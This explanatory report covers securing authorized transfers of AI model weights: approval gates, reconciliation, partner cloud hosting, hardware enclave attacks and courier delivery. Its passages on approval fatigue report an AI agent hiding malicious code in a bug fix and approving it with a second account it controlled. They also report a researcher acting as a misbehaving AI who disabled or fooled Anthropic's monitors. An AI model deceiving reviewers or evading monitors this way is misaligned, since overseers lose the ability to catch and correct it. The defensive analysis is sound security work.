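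The transfer log should ideally show who authorized each transfer, what moved, its source or destination, and when, why and how it moved. Organizations have to verify the logs of their SECRET and TOP SECRET systems in full at least once a month, partly to catch people abusing their transfer privileges. A monthly check can expose repeated abuse, but the theft of a model the day after a check could go unnoticed for about a month.

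### A gate for transfers that software starts

A developer could gate automated transfers with a transfer manifest, which is a signed record of what is to be sent, its size and hash, its source, its destination and the permitted time. The gate might work like this:

1. The system that releases new models writes a manifest for each transfer and signs it.
2. A separate approval service checks the signature, looks up the hash in the developer's inventory of models, and confirms that the destination is on the pinned list and is due a copy.
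3. If everything matches, the approval service issues a permission that covers only that file and that destination and expires within minutes.
4. The gateway at the edge of the enclave opens the exempt route for that permission and closes it after the approved number of bytes.
5. A meter that the transfer team can't alter records how many bytes left and where they went.
6. Another program compares the meter with the manifests after every transfer and closes the route if they disagree.

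Some of the parts are standard. RAND already recommends hashes, digital signatures and a central inventory of production models, though mainly to detect tampering and track models. The permission in step 3 is a capability of the kind Hardy preferred.

Step 4 needs a byte limit because an expiry time alone is too loose. Copying the 2-terabyte example model takes 160 seconds on the fast link, so a five-minute permission would leave time for nearly two copies.

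The comparison in step 6, called reconciliation, reveals the extra copy that a graph of daily volume would hide. The earlier pipeline makes 40 transfers a day, totaling 80 terabytes. If two transfers fail near the end and restart, the meter shows about 84 terabytes. If someone also steals a copy, it shows 86, which looks like a day with three failures. But each restart needs its own manifest, so the developer has 42 manifests that account for 84 terabytes, leaving 2 terabytes unexplained.

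Reconciliation has to allow for some mismatch, because network traffic includes addressing data and repeated packets. If the program tolerates a 2% difference, a thief could hide 40 gigabytes in each transfer and collect a full copy after 50 transfers, in a little over a day. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the theft would take 1,000 transfers and 25 days. The tolerance therefore acts as an egress limit on the exempt route. At 0.1%, it allows 80 gigabytes a day, or just under 1 megabyte per second, about the same as the limit on the ordinary route in the running example.

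Thiergart and colleagues list bandwidth accounting as an additional measure against exfiltration. Anthropic uses a related check. It began signing all its internal token traffic as part of a project to verify that outputs come from a specific set of weights, and it reports that this has already caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". Token traffic is different from weight transfers, but the result suggests that a company can check signatures on a very busy system without being overwhelmed by false alarms.

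### How many approvals people can handle

If two people each spend five minutes on every approval, a reinforcement-learning run that sends out new weights every ten minutes requires 24 person-hours of approval work a day for its 144 updates. The table compares this with other schedules.

| Schedule | Approvals | Person-time |
|---|---|---|
| New model to ten sites, once a month | 10 a month | 1 hour 40 minutes a month |
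| Forty full copies a day | 40 a day | 6 hours 40 minutes a day |
| One update every ten minutes | 144 a day | 24 hours a day |
| The same updates to ten sites, each approved separately | 1,440 a day | 240 hours a day |

People can easily approve monthly deliveries one at a time. For frequent updates, the developer will need standing approvals, in which people approve a whole class of transfers in advance. For example, two people could approve a week of updates to one model, from one trainer to one listed site, with no file larger than 2% of the model. Ten minutes of work would cover 1,008 updates that would take 168 person-hours to approve individually. Software would check each update against those terms and refer any that didn't meet them to people.

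If possible, the standing approval should not cover full copies. If every tenth update includes a full copy, as in Hugging Face's default, those copies would need about 14 approvals and more than two person-hours a day. A developer could include full copies less often, but a site that missed an update would then take longer to catch up.

An attacker who takes over the pipeline can use any standing approval until it expires. A narrow approval that lasts a week limits the damage much better than a broad one that lasts a year, even if the same two people signed both.

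### When both approvers fail together

Two approvers help most when an attacker has to compromise them separately. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each approver's account, and the two are independent. The chance of compromising both is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. If there is also a 0.1% chance that a single event compromises both accounts, such as a breach of their shared login system, the total rises to about 0.11%. The shared event accounts for roughly nine-tenths of that risk.

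With these invented numbers, a third approver would lower the total only to about 0.10%, while halving the chance of the shared event would lower it to 0.06%. A developer should therefore worry less about the number of approvers than about what they share, which may include the login system, the approval software, the laptop brand and the help desk that resets lost security keys. Thiergart and colleagues pair encryption devices from different makers for the same reason. A developer could likewise have the second approver sign with a key that the company's login system can't reset.

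The calculation assumes two named people. If any two of 20 eligible employees can approve a transfer (20 is the number RAND allows to make copies at SL3), the attacker has about a 1.7% chance of compromising at least two of them, which is far larger than the shared risk. The developer can shrink the pool or have the gate pick the second approver at random. With random selection, an attacker who controls two of the 20 accounts has a 1 in 19 chance that a request from one goes to the other. Otherwise, it goes to a colleague who may ask about it.

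The same person or software agent may also control both of the accounts that approve a transfer. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran AI agents on a hacking challenge with internet access and without their normal safeguards. According to rud.is, one agent proposed a change to an open-source project with malicious code hidden inside a real bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. An AI developer can guard against this by tying each approver's security key to an employee whose identity it has checked in person. It should also bar any software agent from approving a request from itself or from another agent under the same control.

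### Approval without scrutiny

Approvers who see only legitimate requests may stop reading them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives some evidence of this. The company's coding tool, Claude Code, asks employees to review commands that are not on their list of permitted commands. Anthropic found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, and thought this was probably because the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious. Most users also approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

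This is one company's judgment about its own staff, given without an error rate, and approving a command matters less than approving a copy of the weights. But the cause Anthropic suggests would also apply to a pipeline with 144 updates a day, where an approver could review more than 52,000 legitimate requests in a year without seeing a theft.

A developer can measure how often approvers miss false requests by planting some and counting how many are approved. If two approvers each miss 30% and judge independently, together they should miss 9%. In practice, the second approver may assume that the first one checked, so the developer should test them as a pair.

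The main remedy is to send people fewer requests. Having a person compare two hashes adds nothing if a program already does it, and the person gets tired. People are more useful for unusual requests, such as a first transfer to a new site, when they can phone the site and ask whether staff there expect a model.

An AI model could review requests that need some judgment, such as the written reasons for a transfer or a change to the transfer code. In a similar role, Claude Opus 4.5 monitors Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for misaligned actions. In a pilot test it caught 91% of 187 subtle simulated attacks, and between 98% and 100% in two other sets. In real use it flags about 10,000 actions a week, which a second model filters and summarizes. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Anthropic had not tested the filter in the same way, so the 91% catch rate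 doesn't measure how many real attacks would reach a person.

A determined opponent may also do better than a simulated one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic in the role of a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming, but a human thief can easily keep notes elsewhere.

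Fixed checks on the hash, size and destination should therefore apply whatever a reviewing model concludes. A clever justification can persuade the model to approve the wrong file, but that file will still fail the hash check.

### Emergency overrides

Most developers will want a way to override the approval requirement in an emergency, such as when a site loses its copy of the model at 3 a.m. and the second approver is asleep. An attacker would want to use that override too.

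Anthropic's vendor traffic shows how an exemption can outlast its purpose. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to rud.is, the company exempted the outside workers who rated its models from the classifiers that block biological weapons requests. The exemption covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The same setting switched off logging of the requests the classifiers would have flagged, so no one noticed the gap for eleven months. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

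A developer can avoid both problems by making an override expire after an hour or so and sending its log to a system that the override can't reach. The override should skip only the second approval, leaving the destination list, the byte limit and the meter in place. An attacker who triggered it could send one extra copy to one trusted site, and staff would have to account for that copy the next day. Keeping a spare encrypted copy at each site would make overrides less common, because a crashed server could reload the weights without a transfer.

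One person should be able to stop a transfer alone. The catalogue's warning about immediate responses applies here, because waiting for a second approver could give a thief the 160 seconds needed to finish.

### Gates that administrators can edit

Pipeline administrators who can also edit the approval gate can remove the second approver, add an account to the list of approvers or turn off the check. Requiring two people to authorize changes to the gate's settings helps, but whoever runs the software that enforces this rule may still be able to bypass it.

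One defense is to have a different team control the gate, as with the list of destinations. Another is to delay rule changes, say by 24 hours, and notify every approver immediately. An attacker would then have to go unnoticed for a day, which restores some of the detection time lost when a route is exempt from egress limits. The delay would rarely disrupt work, since developers usually know about a new site weeks in advance.

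Thiergart and colleagues suggest a stronger method, in which cryptography enforces the rule through "split knowledge". For example, a program can generate a random number as long as the key and combine it with the key bit by bit. One approver keeps the random number, and the other keeps the result. Neither half reveals anything about the key on its own, but together they restore it. If the key decrypts the weights, an administrator who deletes the approval step still can't read the file.

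If the key is split in two, losing either half means losing the key unless the developer keeps a backup, which needs its own protection. The halves also have to be combined on some machine, and an attacker who controls that machine gets the whole key. Combining them inside an attested chip would protect the key better than using an ordinary server. For automated transfers, two services run by different teams could each hold half and release it only after checking the manifest separately.

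### Theft assembled from approved transfers

An attacker may also be able to steal a model through transfers that each qualify for approval individually. Under the standing approval for updates of up to 2% of the model, an attacker who controls the trainer could fill each update with a different 2% slice of the weights and send out the whole model in 50 updates, which would take a little over eight hours. No file would exceed the size limit, and if the attacker also writes the manifests, every file would match its manifest.

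The developer can catch weights disguised as a model update by having the receiving site report the hash of its model after each update. If the file held a slice of the weights instead of a real update, the hash won't match the trainer's. The check fails if the attacker also controls what the trainer reports, so an independent copy of the training software would have to recompute some updates, which takes extra compute.

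Random inspection works well against this kind of theft. If reviewers examined 10% of the updates, they would have a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of examining none of the 50 false ones. Even if they recognized only half of the false files they saw, they would catch the theft about 92% of the time. At five minutes each, about 14 inspections a day would take about 70 minutes. But a 10% sample would catch a single stolen full copy at most one time in ten, so a developer should check every full copy and sample only the small updates.

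The steps may also have separate approvals. One manager might approve an engineer's access to the weights for an experiment, another might approve a new storage location for test results, and a standing approval might cover moving test results to that location. Each decision is reasonable, but together they allow the engineer to move the weights out as "test results".

Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defenses against composition attacks, the equivalent problem on AI chips. The chip's firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, or the chip could run only combined programs that the developer has checked as a whole. A transfer gate could similarly keep a running total for each model and destination and show approvers the earlier approvals that led to a request.

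That would require one record of all three kinds of approval. Anthropic's roadmap includes a similar goal of building central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027 and having AI search them for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. Such a record would let a reviewer see that the engineer with access to the weights had also requested the storage location. It would also be a good target for anyone trying to hide a theft, so its administrators shouldn't be the people who run the transfers.

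## Weights hosted by partners

A transfer can pass every check a developer sets and still give someone else access to the weights. Suppose a developer sends its 2-terabyte model to a cloud company that will sell access to it. The destination is on the pinned list, two people approve the delivery, the hash matches and the meter shows exactly 2 terabytes. The cloud company then has a full copy on its own machines, in a building where it decides who may enter, and the developer's egress limit doesn't apply there.

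The LLaMA and Miqu leaks also began with copies the developers had deliberately sent. Large cloud companies probably guard weights much better than most research groups or early customers do, and they would lose a lot of business if a client caught them stealing. But they host some of the most valuable models at many sites, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models.

### How models reach cloud customers

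Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists where the company's models run. Its main commercial models at the time, including Claude Opus 4.6, were available on Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure, as well as directly from Anthropic. A version for national security work, Claude Gov, runs on the clouds that AWS operates for Secret and Top Secret material. All its users have security clearances, and Anthropic said it did not monitor how they used the model.

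OpenAI's models reach customers in the same way. AWS's *Introducing India cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock* describes a service that sends each request to either of two Indian regions (groups of data centers). Each region presumably holds at least one copy of the weights, so keeping traffic within India takes at least two copies.

In their design paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two ways a developer can use a cloud. The developer can rent machines and build its own service on them, or let the cloud company run the model and sell access to it, as with Bedrock and Vertex AI. The table compares who controls what.

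| | Developer rents machines | Cloud company sells the model |
|---|---|---|
| Whose account holds the weights? | The developer's | The cloud company's |
| Who installs the software that reads them? | The developer | The cloud company |
| Who can start more copies? | The developer | The cloud company |
| Who owns the machines and the building? | The cloud company | The cloud company |

An answer on AWS's support forum, *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, quotes older documentation in which each developer uploaded its model to an "escrow account". Bedrock's own account could call the model there, but the escrow account had no permission to reach Bedrock. AWS now instead describes the deployment accounts mentioned earlier, which developers can't enter.

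Poolside, which makes coding models, tells its customers that its models are encrypted in storage in their Bedrock deployment accounts. That protects the stored file, but a server still has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

### What AWS says about Mantle

Mantle is Amazon's newer system for running models on Bedrock. AWS (2026) describes it as a distributed inference engine that also makes it quicker to add new models. According to AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock*, its console now offers the latest GPT and Claude models through Mantle.

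Mantle follows what AWS calls "zero operator access". AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* (December 2025) explains that no AWS employee can sign in to the machines, because AWS leaves out the usual tools for remote login. AWS also requires every update to the inference software to be signed, and it verifies the signature before installing the update. The services that handle weights run with attestation.

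Most of that post is about protecting customers' prompts, but other AWS statements mention the weights more directly. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, security chief Amy Herzog wrote that Mantle had launched with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights". *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists keeping weights from operators among the requirements for running AI models.

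Nitro is the custom hardware and software that separates AWS customers' machines from AWS staff. Wilson says nobody can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's machine, and AWS has written these restrictions into its service terms. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and affirmed AWS's claims. In 2026, AWS added a component with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that one customer's virtual machine can't read another's. AWS also says its operators can't reach data that customers send to a GPU.

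This is good evidence that an ordinary AWS administrator can't simply open a server and copy a model. It is weaker evidence that the people who build Mantle can't. When a developer rents a machine from AWS, Nitro keeps AWS's staff out, but on Bedrock AWS also writes the software that reads the weights. With no remote login, the main ways to change what a machine does are the automation that manages it and the process for signing updates. AWS doesn't say in the Mantle post how many people have to agree before it signs an update. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that operators who can't log in to a service may still be able to duplicate or reconfigure it through its administrative tools.

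Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe, so a developer also needs a way to check the software for itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the cloud company compiles the program, the developer can't be sure it has no hidden way to reveal the weights, even after reading the source code. They prefer a reproducible build, in which both companies compile the same source code separately and check that the results are identical. AWS offers attestation to customers who rent machines, so a developer that rents can decide which program to trust and have its key service enforce that decision. AWS doesn't say in the Mantle post whether developers whose models run on Bedrock can do the same.

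The protection also depends on which machines run the model. Customers can reach Bedrock through more than one entry point, and AWS's post on the Indian service recommends bedrock-runtime, not bedrock-mantle, for most new applications. A developer would want to know whether every copy of its model runs on Mantle, whichever entry point a customer uses.

### What Anthropic requires of partners

According to Anthropic's May 2025 report on its Level 3 security protections, the company requires partners to have "equivalent security controls", including multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, role-based access, integrity checks, logical separation, protection against insiders, audit logs, penetration tests (simulated attacks by hired testers), and "access approval controls for model deployments".

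The last item is the closest to approval gating. It suggests that someone has to approve access when a partner puts a model into service, but Anthropic doesn't say who approves, whether one person is enough, or whether Anthropic takes part. If only the partner approves access, the approvals protect the weights much better from a rogue engineer than from a senior executive who can instruct the approvers.

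The list doesn't mention an egress limit, destination pinning or attested key release. Anthropic may still require them, since it introduces the list with "including". A partner could use an egress limit, because the machines that serve one model send out mostly text wherever they are. But the partner would have to isolate those machines from the rest of its network, and it would have the same trouble with exceptions as the developer does.

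The February 2026 risk report describes an Anthropic control that blocks anyone from writing model weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter, which is a form of destination pinning. If a partner's deployment account is inside that perimeter, the perimeter includes an account that Anthropic may not be able to enter. If the account is outside, each delivery needs an exception.

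Two other controls limit what a thief can do with stolen credentials. People with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks, like the Okta setting that stopped the Drift attacker. These controls would do little against a partner's employee, who would use the partner's accounts from inside the partner's network.

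Anthropic redacted some of the caveats on its controls in the August 2026 risk report, so outsiders can't tell whether the storage restriction has exceptions for partners.

### Physical attacks on attested hardware

Trusted execution environments are meant to stop even a machine's owner from reading what it is running, which makes them appealing for partner hosting. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat several of the leading ones, using an attack they called *TEE.fail*.

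The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers extracted cryptographic keys from machines that use Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two technologies for isolating whole virtual machines. In some cases, they obtained the secret keys used to sign attestation documents from fully updated machines that still passed as trustworthy. They used such keys to defeat the confidential computing feature on Nvidia's GPUs and run AI software without any of the feature's protections. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had cited roughly $170,000 for a similar setup.

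The attestation keys matter most for authorized transfers, because attested key release relies on their signatures. If an attacker can forge a signature, the developer's key service could send the decryption key for the weights to an unprotected machine. The developer would see a normal request, and the transfer log would look correct.

Two other attacks from the preceding weeks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek. TEE.fail worked on the newer type, DDR5, so it affected Intel's and AMD's latest protections. According to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), the three attacks raised questions about "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" from companies that make and use this hardware.

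SC Media reported that Intel and AMD both published advisories but that neither planned to issue a fix. That fits the vendors' security claims, which exclude physical attacks. A cloud customer who hears that the hardware keeps everyone out may not know about this exception.

Attackers don't always need physical access. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered model weights by observing encrypted memory. In February 2025, Google found a flaw in how AMD chips checked updates to their internal code. The flaw would have let an attacker load a malicious update.

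These results don't show that anyone can steal a model from Bedrock. The researchers attacked Intel, AMD and Nvidia technology, while Mantle's attestation uses Amazon's Nitro hardware. Wilson says one of the Nitro chips protects against physical attacks, but he doesn't say how strong an attack it can withstand. The 330,000 lines of proof cover the software that separates virtual machines, not what someone could do with physical access to the server.

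The low cost of TEE.fail matters more when a developer ships encrypted weights to a small hosting company or to a customer's own building, where one employee might need only $1,000 and an evening. It hardly changes what executives at a cloud company could do, because the company could always have afforded $170,000.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's two highest security levels call for trusted execution environments with protection against physical attacks. On this evidence, the Intel and AMD features alone don't provide that protection. A developer that uses them at a partner's site still has to rely on locked racks, cameras and vetted staff, which the partner controls.

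### The dispute over Anthropic's commitment

In November 2025, as Microsoft began to offer Claude, a critic outside Anthropic publicly accused the company of violating version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy sets out the protections that Anthropic's more dangerous models need. For models at Level 3, Anthropic said it would evaluate whether it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it listed the attackers it meant.

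The critic's argument had five steps:

1. Anthropic's list included "corporate espionage teams" and made no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude.
2. Claude is available in many AWS, Google and Microsoft regions, so ordinary data centers there probably hold its weights.
3. A senior executive at one of those companies could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
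4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably not meeting its commitment.

The critic didn't think a theft was likely, estimating a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it and a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year. The critic didn't call Anthropic's choice especially reckless, and objected mainly that a company's actions should match its written commitments.

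Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied its Level 3 protections everywhere it deployed models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partners. According to the critic, he also pointed to Anthropic's May 14, 2025, update to the policy, which put "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of Level 3 security about a week before the company launched Claude Opus 4.

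That moved the argument to the meaning of "insider". A second Anthropic employee at first defended a broad reading that could include trusted people at partner companies. The critic thought this might exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorized access to weights. He then explained that by a sophisticated insider he had meant someone with that authorized access. He thought Anthropic still had to guard against partner staff who could reach the machines but weren't authorized to access the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, although he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

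The policy's wording supports the critic on who counts as an insider, because Anthropic attached its definitions to the phrase "internal employees", which most readers would take to mean its own staff. But it defined a sophisticated insider as someone with access to "systems that process model weights", which is broader than authorized access to the weights. If partner staff did count as insiders, this definition would exempt a technician who repairs the servers, contrary to what the employee said he meant.

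Anthropic also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that could develop attacks using previously unknown flaws. Amazon, Google and Microsoft arguably belong among them, but the critic answered that a company with physical access to the machines wouldn't need unknown flaws.

In the end, the employee thought the two sides agreed about the first step and mainly disagreed about whether such a team could extract the weights. Another commenter, citing Nitro and NCC Group's review, answered that standing next to a server doesn't give anyone access to its data. A different commenter argued that cloud companies could make up for imperfect hardware with other safeguards, and that the critic hadn't identified a specific attack that would get past them. The critic pointed to the long history of attacks by people with physical access, and to protections that Pattern Labs and Anthropic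 recommend but ordinary data centers mostly lack.

TEE.fail supports the critic's general point about physical access, but outsiders don't know which machines hold Claude's weights, what protects them, or who can get near them. The second step is also uncertain, because a cloud company can list a model in its catalog and pass requests to the developer's own servers. Public evidence therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic kept its commitment.

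The phrase "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" also leaves room for disagreement. Anthropic could be highly protected against almost every corporate spy and still be exposed to three companies. Some commenters thought those companies would never try to steal the weights, because the theft would be a serious crime and getting caught would hurt them far more than the weights would help. The critic replied that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks. Fear of punishment makes theft less likely, but most readers would probably expect a security standard to cover technical defenses as well.

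Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3 in February 2026. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with an overall estimate of each kind of risk, and puts its plans for improvement in a separate roadmap. It kept the Level 3 label because it found the term useful as a description, but said it had dropped some aspects of the earlier policies.

The security appendix to the February report still covers corporate spies but not sophisticated insiders, and says that stopping those insiders would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that its protections met a list of criteria. The new appendix instead describes what the security program is designed to do, so a critic can dispute the description or the risk estimate but would find it harder to say that Anthropic broke a rule.

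The appendix doesn't specify whether a partner's employees count as insiders. Anthropic could settle that part of the dispute by publishing its employee's distinction between partner staff authorized to access the weights and those who can access only the machines.

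## Replacing network transfers with isolated sites and physical media

Destination pins and approval gates make an exempt route safer, but a developer could also do without one. Each site would apply its egress limit to all its network traffic, and people would carry full copies of the weights between sites on encrypted drives.

### One building per enclave

The SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires each Weight Enclave to sit in a single facility. A developer can have enclaves at several facilities but can't connect them directly over a network. Any transfer too large for an enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. These rules fall under SC-7(21), the government catalogue's entry on isolating parts of a system.

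Every system that reads the weights directly goes inside an enclave, whether it trains the model, runs it or studies its internals. Offices and other computers belong to the wider SL5 Network, which can link distant buildings. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore send prompts to a model in another state, but a copy of the weights can reach San Francisco only on a physical drive.

The drive requirement exists partly because it is unclear whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state. If nobody can, Thiergart and colleagues write, the requirement would severely restrict or rule out training one model across distant sites. They ask for evidence that might change it. Their one example of a workaround, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning at several sites that exchange gradients by drive once a day.

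In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt suggested a similar idea of carrying weights by hand from a training site to an inference site. The training site could then have even tighter upload limits, but the plan depends on the two phases being very distinct. He didn't specify a method of transport, but suggested using whatever seems most secure for "very valuable but physically tiny items". Reinforcement learning suits this plan poorly because the trainer needs fresh output from the running model at every step.

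The main advantage of physical drives is that an attacker can't take one remotely. Someone has to be at the site or on the delivery route. That rules out many criminals, but it is a much smaller obstacle for a state that can recruit a courier.

### How much a drive carries

The average speed of a drive is the amount of data on it divided by the length of the trip. For 2 terabytes and a six-hour trip:

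2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 21,600 seconds ≈ 93 megabytes per second

That is 93 times the limit in the running example. At 1 gigabyte per second, copying the data on and off the drives adds perhaps an hour to the trip. A second drive in the same bag doubles the throughput, but the data still takes six hours to arrive.

A courier trip of six hours each way is fast enough to deliver a new model every week, but too slow for reinforcement learning that updates the weights every ten minutes, because the trainer would have produced 36 newer versions by the time a drive arrived. Delivering the 40 full copies a day in the earlier pipeline would keep 20 teams of couriers traveling around the clock, so most developers would presumably refresh their sites less often.

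### Updates that fit under the limit

After the first copy arrives on a drive, a developer may be able to send later changes over the ordinary rate-limited connection. If 1% of a 2-terabyte model changes, the new values total 20 gigabytes, which would take about 5.6 hours to send at 1 megabyte per second. The update must also identify which weights changed, and listing their positions can take more space than the values.

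In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with five kinds of reinforcement learning and found that an update changed 0.6% to 0.7% of the weights in the usual 16-bit format. Their simplest encoding uses six bytes per changed weight, two for its value and four for its position. Storing the gaps between positions and compressing the values cuts this to about 3.2 bytes per changed weight, which makes an update about a hundredth the size of a full copy.

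For 2 terabytes of 16-bit weights, an update is 20 gigabytes with positions included, which is consistent with the estimate of 5.6 hours. Across four models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, updates were 60 to 101 times smaller than full copies. An update only 60 times smaller would take a little over nine hours.

A coarser number format removes more of the small changes. When Hu and colleagues rounded the weights to one byte each, only 0.0655% of them changed. If the running example's 2 trillion one-byte weights changed at the same rate, an update would need about 6.6 gigabytes, even with four bytes to record the position of each changed weight, and could be sent within the egress limit in under two hours. This estimate extrapolates far from a model with 30 billion parameters.

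In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) tested sending weight updates instead of full copies during live training over the public internet. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average update was 108 megabytes and a full copy was 14 gigabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, the update would take under two minutes and the full copy almost four hours.

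These savings apply to one training step at a time. Over eight steps, Miahi and Belilovsky still found that fewer than 2% of the weights changed in five models of up to 7 billion parameters. But they cite 2025 work by Mukherjee and colleagues that compared checkpoints further apart and found changes in 5% to 30% of the parameters. At 5%, an update to the 16-bit example would be about 160 gigabytes and take nearly two days to send over the limited connection. Delivering a drive in six hours is faster than that connection for anything over about 22 gigabytes.

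A developer could raise the limit to fit frequent updates, but that also speeds up theft. The limit has to let one update through in the time between updates. A full copy, which is larger by the compression ratio, then takes:

time to steal a full copy = time between updates × compression ratio

The size of the model cancels out. The table uses a ratio of 100 and the 2-terabyte example.

| Time between updates | Limit needed | Time to steal a full copy |
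|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 33 MB/s | 17 hours |
| 1 hour | 5.6 MB/s | 4 days |
| 6 hours | 0.9 MB/s | 25 days |
| 1 day | 0.2 MB/s | 100 days |

The figures for longer intervals are somewhat optimistic, since a day of training steps changes more weights than one step does. The protection is poor at ten-minute intervals. If a thief needs only a tenth of the data, as RAND advises developers to assume, 17 hours becomes about 100 minutes.

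The thief would do much worse by collecting only the updates, because they don't add up to a working model without the previous copy. A long series of updates also reveals less than its combined size suggests, because the same weights keep changing. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth update, roughly three-quarters of the changed positions had changed before. Ten updates that each change 0.6% of the weights might therefore expose around 3% of them, not 6%.

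Sending the base by drive and the updates by network forces a thief to get into both channels, unless they already have an old copy. Greenblatt also suggested repeatedly shuffling the order of the model's neurons, which doesn't change the model's answers but prevents pieces stolen at different times from fitting together. The sending and receiving sites would have to shuffle in the same way. Otherwise nearly every weight would appear to change, and each update would be as large as a full copy.

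### Custody, loss and keys

Companies already carry models by hand. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases in May 2025, for installation on the Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado was running o3 on a classified network.

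The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* describes Chinese engineers who carried hard drives to a Malaysian data center to build AI models. They split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs, and returned with several hundred gigabytes of data, including model parameters. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune (2025). The engineers were carrying their own company's work, but a thief could carry out a stolen model the same way.

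Egress limits don't cover data carried out on physical drives, so a site also needs controls at its exits. In Greenblatt's strictest design, nothing leaves the data center except people, and guards search and scan them on the way out. He noted that this could still miss storage devices with no metal in them. A site that ships weights on drives has to let some of them through, and guards can't tell an authorized drive from a stolen one by its appearance. Firewalls have the same problem with transfers on network routes that are exempt from egress limits.

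Two people could load numbered drives into a sealed case, and the guard could check the count and the seal against the transfer manifest. Software still writes the drives, and an attacker who controls it could put the weights on a drive that everyone expects to hold log files. A separate machine should read every outgoing drive and compare its contents with the manifest. Drives should also travel in one direction only. If the receiving site destroys them on arrival, nobody can use the return trip to take data out.

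Thiergart and colleagues require two authorized people to be present at all times in the areas where SL5 systems operate, but their draft has little about transporting storage media. The government catalogue has a family of controls for storage media, including transport and wiping. The draft doesn't add to it, probably because the first version covers only measures that take years to prepare.

Drives also go missing. At a hypothetical loss rate of one drive per 10,000 trips, a developer that makes ten deliveries a month has about a 1% chance of losing at least one drive in a year. With 40 deliveries a day, the chance is about 77%. A developer that relies on couriers every day should expect losses, and it won't know whether a missing drive was stolen or misplaced.

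Encryption makes a lost drive mostly harmless, as long as the key is somewhere else. The easiest mistake is to send the key in the same bag or give the courier the password. A developer can instead send the key over the egress-limited connection, but only after the receiving site reports that the drive has arrived with its seal intact. The key is only 32 bytes, so the limit barely delays it.

With the chip-level pins described earlier, the key can go on the drive, encrypted so that only the receiving chips can decrypt it. Somebody still has to confirm that the public keys belong to those chips, because an attacker who substitutes their own keys would receive a drive they can read.

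Tools for locking weights on a physical drive to approved hardware are immature. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard proposed by the company OPAQUE for a record that ties a set of weights to particular hardware. Such a record would suit a drive well, but the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips, so it doesn't show that real hardware would enforce the restriction.

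### Anthropic's prototypes

The best public evidence on whether a large developer could work this way comes from Anthropic. Its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety roadmap, shows that in February the company was considering a project to run a very small imitation of its main workflows under extreme security. By early April it had chosen the project and begun work. The plan included isolated networks, "green lines" for limited remote connections, and matching physical controls. Anthropic also wanted to find out how much productivity it would lose.

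On May 5, Anthropic postponed the initial analysis from May 15 to September 30 so it could work on more ordinary security improvements. It said its early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. This conflicts only somewhat with the plans of the SL5 Task Force, which is aiming for 2028 or 2029 and warns that developers can't add the necessary buildings and hardware at short notice.

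By October 19, Anthropic had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss in productivity. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production. It said it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

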